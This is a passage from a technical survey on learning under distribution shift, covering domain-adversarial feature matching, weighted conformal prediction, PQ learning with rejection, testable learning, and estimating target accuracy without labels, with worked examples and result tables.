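Matching feature distributions can also hide a lack of overlap. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs lie in a square divided into four quarters. The source covers the upper left and lower right, the target covers the other two, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Each coordinate is uniformly distributed in both source and target, so an encoder that keeps only one coordinate matches the distributions perfectly.

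Each coordinate also allows zero source error, since the upper half of the source is entirely on the left. The vertical coordinate gives a perfect classifier for the target. The horizontal coordinate gives a classifier that outputs 1 on the left, which is wrong for every target input. Importance weights estimated from the horizontal coordinate would all be 1, as if there were no shift.

Johansson and colleagues separate these problems in a new bound. For losses between 0 and 1,

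R_T(h) ≤ weighted source error + lack of support + information loss.

The first term, the weighted source error, weights each example by the ratio of target to source feature density where the source density is above a chosen minimum, and by 1 elsewhere. The second term is the amount by which target probability exceeds source probability where the source density is below that minimum. Users can estimate both terms from the usual data. The third term depends on what the encoder discarded, and estimating it requires target labels. With the horizontal coordinate as the feature, the first two terms are 0 and the third is 1.

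Features lose no information if the original input can be recovered from them, but such features cannot repair a lack of overlap. Discarding information may therefore be the only way to create overlap, and there is no way to check from the usual data whether the discarded information mattered.

Matching can be harmful even when overlap holds. In one experiment, both source and target contained plain handwritten digits, but some digits were missing from the target. The source covered everything in the target, so ordinary training was a good choice. DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed. A new classifier trained on the same features with target labels was still accurate, so the features had kept most of the relevant information. Training on source labels had produced the wrong classifier.

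### A looser kind of matching

Wu and colleagues instead require only that the source cover the target in the feature space. Their condition is p_T(z)/p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every feature value z, so no importance weight computed from the features exceeds 1 + β. In the cats and dogs example, β = 0.5 is enough to allow a perfect classifier, because cats are 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source.

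One version of the method changes how DANN compares the two samples. In each batch, it uses only the fraction 1/(1 + β) of source examples that the domain classifier rates most similar to target examples. The encoder is no longer trained to match the rest to target examples.

This condition still permits the wrong encoder in Zhao and colleagues' example, so Wu and colleagues need a further assumption for their guarantee. The simplest form of this assumption is that the target consists of connected clusters, each of which has a single label and overlaps the source. The encoder must be continuous and keep the two source classes a fixed distance apart. It then cannot send part of a cluster to one class and part to the other, so the labels in the overlap determine the rest. A source of small and medium-sized animals and a target of medium-sized and large ones might qualify. Zhao and colleagues'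 example does not, because its target does not overlap the source.

Their general theorem allows exceptions:

R_T(h) ≤ (1 + β)·R_S(h) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)·δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the target probability where the density ratio is too large, δ₂ is the source probability outside the two well-separated classes, and δ₃ is the target probability not connected to the source by a path of inputs with the same label. With β = 0.5, a source error of 2%, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1% and δ₃ = 5%, the bound is 14%. Users cannot estimate δ₃ without target labels.

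The table gives target accuracy in per cent for two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source always contained all ten digits in equal proportions. The last column is for the version with selected source examples and β = 4.

| Source and target | Digits in target | Source data only | DANN | Looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
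| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

The writing style differs in every row, and the proportions of the digits also differ in the rows with half of the digits. The rule for reading a digit is presumably the same throughout. DANN did worse than training on the source alone in three of the four rows with missing digits, while looser matching did better in all four. However, the results of looser matching depend on β. In the second row, β = 1 should be enough in theory, because each remaining digit is twice as common in the target, but it gave only 49.1%.

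### How often real shifts are covariate shifts

Most of these experiments keep the labelling rule fixed by design. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how often it stays fixed in practice, using data on income, health insurance, moving house, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They compared data from different places or years, with labels for both source and target, and trained 22 methods with 200 settings each.

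To separate the causes of a drop in accuracy, they used a method that compares the source and target labelling rules on a shared input distribution. Its density is proportional to p_S(x)·p_T(x)/(p_S(x) + p_T(x)), which is high only where inputs are common in both source and target. Because both rules are compared on the same distribution of inputs, any remaining difference in error must come from the labelling rule.

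They counted 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of them, a change in the labelling rule accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same count.) The table shows seven cases they selected to represent a range of shifts. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy across all the trained models that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

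| Data | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to labelling rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
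| Health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is an artificial covariate shift, which Liu and colleagues built because they found few natural ones. They sampled 80% of the source from people of about 25 or younger and 80% of the target from older people. In the two rows where the inputs account for most of the drop, models with higher source accuracy also tended to have higher target accuracy. In the other rows, source accuracy predicted target accuracy much less well.

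Weights might not be able to reverse the drop in the last row. Few young people earn more than $50,000, so it may be harder to predict whether an older person does than whether a young person does.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the changes in the labelling rule. The same education and occupation may imply a different income in Puerto Rico than in California because the two places differ in wages and living costs, which the records do not include. Adding them could restore covariate shift but reduce overlap, as with longer patient records.

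They expect such changes to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. Covariate shift is therefore more plausible for such data, but overlap may fail, as it does between plain digits and digits on colour photographs.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised in August 2025) expands the study and reaches the same conclusion about which shifts are most common. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight tabular datasets, with 90,000 settings in total. Methods designed to be robust to shifts, including DRO, did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing its settings mattered more than which distributions DRO guarded against. Because the pairs mix changes in the inputs with changes in the labelling rule, these results do not show how the methods would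 compare under covariate shift alone.

The 2023 study found that a small labelled sample from the target helped considerably. It also proposed choosing where to collect labels by fitting one model to the source and one to the target, both weighted towards the shared inputs, and finding the groups on which their predictions differ most. Between California and Puerto Rico, these groups included college graduates in business and education jobs.

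## Guarantees for learners that may abstain or test the data (from 2019)

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must give every target input a single label. In the twelve-point example, either label for an even point is wrong in one of the two versions. But the answer "0 or 1" is right in both, and a learner that abstains makes no error in either. Since 2019, several groups have proved guarantees for learners that may give more than one label or abstain. Some of these guarantees hold for every covariate shift, but the user may get vague answers or none.

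### Prediction sets with known weights

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If source and target are the same, it can turn any predictor into a method whose sets contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended it to covariate shift with known weights. For numerical labels, the faster of their two versions works as follows:

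1. Train a predictor h on part of the labelled source data.
2. On the remaining n source examples, the calibration set, compute the scores |y_i − h(x_i)|.
3. For a new target input x, add up the calibration weights and w(x) to get a total. Give each score the probability w(x_i)/total, and give the remaining probability, w(x)/total, to an infinite score.
4. Find the smallest q such that the scores up to q have a combined probability of at least 90%.
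5. Output the interval from h(x) − q to h(x) + q.

The infinite score stands in for the new example's own score, which the user can't compute without the label.

To see why this works, suppose we know all n + 1 examples but not which is the new one. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each example's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because the labelling rule is the same for every example and cancels out. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, so it is no higher than their 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. Replacing the unknown score with an infinite one can only widen the interval.

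The guarantee holds at any sample size, for any predictor and any shift with overlap. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor. But the 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and target inputs, so it can be lower for some groups of people.

Suppose the calibration set has 20 people from the earlier two-group example, 18 from A with weight 0.556 each and two from B with weight 5 each. The predictor is off by at most 2 for everyone in A, and by 3 and 6 for the two in B. The table shows the probabilities from step 3.

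| New person's group | Scores up to 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 | Infinite score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.6% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 2.7% | h(x) ± 6 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | all numbers |

For a new person from B, the finite scores have only 80% of the weight, so the interval is infinite, which makes it certain to contain the label but useless. With 50 people in the same proportions, the infinite score's share would fall to 9.1% and the interval would be finite. In general, a 90% interval is infinite if w(x) is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight, or about n/9. For a weight of 200,000, as in the rare group C, a finite interval would require about 1.8 million calibration examples.

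Even finite intervals can be wider than necessary. If there is no shift and no scores are tied, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction is at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues note that no comparable upper limit seems possible for the weighted version without further assumptions about the weights.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test labels without the shift but only 82.2% with it. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without the shift, and the increase was about what one would expect from the smaller effective sample size. The test was easy for logistic regression, since the logarithm of the true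 weight was linear in the inputs. Random forests also gave good average coverage, but some of their intervals were much longer.

The same method works for label shift if the weights are ratios of label probabilities, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

### Coverage when the weights are unknown

Good coverage with estimated weights in one experiment is not a guarantee. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, studied what a method can promise if the user knows only that covariate shift and overlap hold. They wanted the sets to miss the true label for at most a fraction ε of target inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Suppose a method achieves this for every such shift with continuous inputs and labels. They prove that, for each of these shifts and almost every possible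 label y,

probability that the set for a random target input leaves out y ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = δ = 5%, prediction sets for a patient's blood pressure would have to include almost any given number, even an absurd one, at least 90% of the time, even if the actual data have no shift. Similar results hold for discrete labels and for the average coverage that conformal prediction guarantees.

This follows from the indistinguishability argument. Continuous inputs almost never repeat, so two samples that look alike may come from different, finely interleaved regions. The label could be y throughout the target's regions, while the source gives those regions so little probability that no source example falls in them. A method that has to cover this case must include y.

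*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes how any valid prediction set can be converted into a test for covariate shift, meaning a test of whether the labelling rule is the same in source and target. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if such a test is valid for all continuous distributions, it can't detect a difference more often than it raises false alarms.

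This result does not apply when the weights have a known upper limit W. The target miss rate is then at most W times the source miss rate, so ordinary conformal prediction with a source miss rate of ε/W is enough. With W = 5, a user who wants 90% coverage on the target needs 98% coverage on the source. In the hard example from 2012, where W is 2, the sets would be valid but would almost always contain both labels.

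If the weights are known, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with probability w(x)/W, so the remaining examples follow the target distribution. Of the 1,000 people in the two-group example, this would keep all 100 from B and about 100 of the 900 from A. If the user has only a confidence interval for each weight, the method builds prediction sets that allow for this uncertainty.

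Qiu and colleagues instead accept a guarantee that becomes exact only as the data grow. Their method, PredSet-1Step, gives each input a set of labels, containing every label whose score, such as a classifier's probability, is above a threshold. For each candidate threshold, it combines estimated weights with an estimated miss rate at each input to estimate how often the sets would miss the true label on the target. It then picks the highest threshold at which an upper confidence limit for this rate is below ε, provided the same holds at every lower threshold.

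The method reached its intended coverage in simulations and on data about HIV risk in South Africa. But its theory requires bounded weights. The guaranteed confidence can also fall short of 1 − δ by an amount of order n^(1/4) · √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the errors of the two estimates. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/3), halving the shortfall requires about 4,000 times as much data.

### Declining to label some inputs

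Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let a classifier reject inputs, which means that it gives them no label. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a class H of finite VC dimension v, but source and target can be any two distributions, with or without overlap. The learner gets n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier must meet two conditions:

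- It mislabels at most a fraction ε of target inputs. Rejected inputs do not count as errors.
- It rejects at most a fraction ε of source inputs.

This is called PQ learning, after the letters for the source and target distributions. It limits rejections of source inputs because no learner could always meet a limit on target rejections when the target may lie entirely outside the source. The source limit rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything and protects target inputs with moderate weights. In the two-group example, where no weight exceeds 5, a classifier that rejects 1% of the source rejects at most 5% of the target.

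Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Run ERM on the source examples to get a classifier h.
2. Search H for a classifier h′ that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, reject every input where they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

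ERM can also do the search in step 2. The user builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each source example, with the label h gives it, and one copy of each remaining target input, with the opposite of the label h gives it. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the required h′.

The true rule is always one of the candidates for h′, because it agrees with h on all the source examples. The algorithm would therefore not have stopped if h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the target sample. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects an example in its source sample, and because the VC dimension is finite, this implies that it rejects few new source inputs.

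Suppose H contains the true rules of both versions of the twelve-point example. They agree on every odd point and disagree on every even point, so Rejectron rejects all the even points. It makes no errors in either version and rejects no source inputs. This is consistent with the indistinguishability argument, because any label for an even point would be wrong in one version, but Rejectron gives those points no label. However, the user gets no predictions for the target.

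The assumption about H is essential. With threshold rules, only two labellings are consistent with the source, and they disagree only at point 0, so Rejectron rejects that point and labels the other five even points 0. In version 1, this is wrong for five sixths of the target. The 2012 lower bound does not contradict the guarantee, because a class that contains the true rule in that example has a VC dimension of |X|/2, which makes the guarantee useless at moderate sample sizes.

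Rejectron mislabels at most a fraction 2ε* of target inputs and rejects at most a fraction ε* of source inputs, where ε* = √(8v·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n. For threshold rules with δ = 5%, these limits are 19% and 9% at n = 10,000, and about 2% and 1% at n = 1,000,000. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner can do better than order √(v/n), even with unlimited target inputs. Reducing ε from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 25 times as many labels, versus about five times as many in ordinary realizable learning.

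If the best rule in H has an error of up to 2% on both source and target, no learner can guarantee that target errors and source rejections both stay below 5%.

Unlabelled target inputs are essential here because they reveal where the target is concentrated. A single lung scan of a COVID patient might look ordinary next to the pre-2019 scans a classifier was trained on, but a dense cluster of such scans would stand out. In a test with handwritten letters, the experimenters took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of it to the target sample. SelectiveNet, whose rejection rule does not use target inputs, mislabelled all the copies. A simplified version of Rejectron, which rejects any input that a second classifier identifies as a target input, had low rates of both error and source rejection at a suitable cut-off. It also did well when half of the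 target was capital letters, which the training data lacked.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, where a system trained to imitate an expert may stop partway through a task.

### Rejecting inputs efficiently

Rejectron requires exact ERM on an artificially labeled dataset, which can take impractically long for many classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, a weaker requirement than exact ERM. A reliable learner must almost entirely avoid one type of error, such as false positives, and make as few errors of the other type as that allows.

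Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs by predicted label. Among the inputs labelled 0, it trains another classifier to recognize target inputs while almost never flagging a correctly labelled source input. It rejects whatever this classifier flags, and repeats until it can flag few additional target inputs. It then does the same among the inputs labelled 1.

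An example with four points shows why the learner separates the inputs first. Let H be the set of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The source consists of two opposite points, u and −u, and the target also includes v and −v. The source labels do not determine the labels of v and −v, so the learner should reject both. No halfspace in H contains both v and −v, so none can separate them from u and −u. Once the learner has separated the inputs, each part contains one source point and one new point, and a halfspace in H can tell them apart.

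The difficulty of PQ learning depends on the class. Parity rules, which check whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, are PQ-learnable in polynomial time. The learner rejects any input whose label does not follow from the training examples by linear algebra. Conjunctions, which check whether certain bits are all 1, are easy to learn without a shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would also solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning formulas that combine many conjunctions with "or".

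*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first PQ algorithms for halfspaces and several other classes that are efficient in high dimensions without relying on an unspecified ERM or reliable learner. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces that does not restrict the distributions, but the learner must be able to query the label of any input it chooses. Someone must then label those inputs, some of which may not resemble any of the real data.

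### Accepting or refusing a whole task

Some users need either a classifier for every target input or a clear warning not to use one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner for this purpose. It knows the source input distribution, for example a standard normal one, and gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either outputs a classifier or refuses the task. In the realizable case, where one rule in H is perfect on both source and target, it must satisfy two conditions:

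- **Soundness.** The probability that it outputs a classifier with a target error above ε is at most δ.
- **Completeness.** If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it outputs a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner may refuse any task with a shift, even a harmless one. Soundness also does not guarantee that a classifier the learner returns is good with probability 1 − δ. If the learner refuses a task 97% of the time, the classifiers it returns the other 3% of the time could all be bad, and it would still meet the condition with δ = 5%.

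A simple test works for threshold rules. The source labels place the true cut-off between the highest input labelled 1 and the lowest input labelled 0, and the learner refuses if this gap contains too many target inputs. It would refuse if the gap held 60% of the target, as could happen in the strip example from the first section. Without a shift, the gap almost certainly holds few target inputs once the source sample is large enough.

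With many variables, finding all the inputs where plausible rules disagree can be much harder. Klivans and colleagues give a more general algorithm based on moments, which are averages of products of input variables:

1. Compute the target averages of all products of up to 2k variables, counting repeats.
2. Refuse if any of them differs noticeably from its known source value.
3. Otherwise, code the labels as −1 and 1, fit a polynomial of degree k to the source labels by least squares, and use its sign as the classifier.

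The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so if the moments match, the two polynomials are about as far apart on the target as on the source. The algorithm works for classes in which every rule lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on the source. When the moments match, these two polynomials and the fitted one are also close together on the target. The true rule lies between the first two everywhere, so the fitted polynomial is close to it on the target.

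The learner does not have to show that the two distributions are equal, which could take exponentially many samples. But even a modest degree takes a lot of computation, since 100 variables with k = 2 have about 4.6 million such products. The table shows running times for d variables. The O omits constants, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted too.

| Class | Source inputs | Running time |
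|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Normal, and other log-concave distributions | polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, realizable case | Normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces, general case | Normal, or uniform on ±1 values | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Normal, or uniform on ±1 values | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on ±1 values | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

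The learner in the second row checks more than moments. If both labels occur in the source sample, it locates the boundary very precisely and checks that few target inputs fall near it. If only one label occurs, it checks the moments and then gives every input that label. With 100 variables and ε = 5%, learning takes about 100³ steps in the realizable case and 100⁴⁰⁰ in the general case, ignoring constants.

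### The limits of an efficient test

Some classes are much harder to learn with this guarantee than without a shift. For convex sets with normal inputs, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when d is large and ε and δ are at most 0.1. Ordinary learning takes about 2^√d steps, up to factors in the exponent. In high dimensions, normal inputs nearly all lie close to a sphere, so a convex set can include or exclude each of a huge number of points separately. The source labels therefore give little information about the target labels, but completeness requires the learner to accept a target sample that looks just like the source.

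If no rule in H is perfect, the error bound gets worse. The moment algorithm then guarantees a target error of at most 32λ_H + ε, which is 32% plus ε when the joint error λ_H is 1%. With unlimited computing time, a bound of 2λ_H + ε is possible.

No learner can guarantee an error much below λ_H. The proof gives the target the same input distribution as the source but reverses every target label. This violates covariate shift, but a similar example satisfies it. In that example, the target is uniform over a huge finite set of points drawn at random from a continuous source distribution, and the labels are reversed only at those points. Covariate shift holds because the points have zero probability under the source, and a moderate-sized sample of target inputs looks the same as one from the source.

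Work from 2026 has improved the error bounds and clarified the cost in computing time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives algorithms that must also accept shifts up to a tolerance θ. Their target error is at most

λ_H + lowest source error in H + 4√θ + ε.

If λ_H and the lowest source error are both 1%, this bound is 2% plus ε when θ is zero, compared with 32% plus ε for the moment algorithm. Raising the tolerance θ to 0.01% adds 4 percentage points, and raising it to 1% adds 40. The covered classes include arbitrary combinations of k halfspaces, but the running time grows extremely fast with k and 1/ε.

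A PQ learner can also accept or refuse a whole task, refusing if it would reject too many target inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models* proves a converse for learners that must work with any source distribution. Accepting or refusing tasks for halfspaces, without restricting the source, is therefore at least as hard as learning intersections of many halfspaces, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. Knowing the source distribution is thus an important assumption behind the running times in the table.

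*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies whether the slow running time for halfspaces in the general case is necessary. Ordinary learning with noisy labels takes about as long for a broad family of algorithms, but that lower bound does not directly apply here because error bounds that depend on λ_H are weaker guarantees. The paper proposes measuring error by multiaccuracy instead, which requires a predictor's errors to be nearly uncorrelated with every function in a chosen class.

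### Estimating accuracy without target labels

A user who already has a classifier may only want to know its target error. The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues also applies to this problem. If the assumptions allow two different labelling rules for the target, a classifier that follows one rule makes no errors if that rule is true, but makes some if the other is true. Under covariate shift with overlap, the user can estimate the target error from the weighted source error.

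Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses the classifier's confidence, such as the highest probability it gives to any label, instead of weights.

1. On held-out source data, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs with confidence below t.

For example, if the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 held-out source images wrong, t is set so that 80 of the 1,000 fall below it. If 210 of 1,000 target images fall below the same t, the estimated target error is 21%.

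Classifier 1 in the two-group example misclassifies 5% of A and 40% of B. If 5% of A and 40% of B have confidence below t, ATC gives the correct target error of 22.5%. But if confidence is unrelated to group, 8.5% of each group falls below t, and ATC estimates an error of only 8.5%. The user could detect this by comparing the error rate with the share of low-confidence inputs in each group of the source data, but not for a group that the source lacks.

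ATC beat earlier methods in tests that included artificially corrupted images, newly collected versions of standard test sets, and subpopulations missing from the training data. A threshold chosen on the source usually worked well on these targets too. The method needs neither weights nor overlap, but it has no error bound and gives no warning when it fails. In the twelve-point example, ATC would give the same estimate in both versions for a classifier that always predicts 0, although the true target error is 100% in version 1 and zero in version 2.
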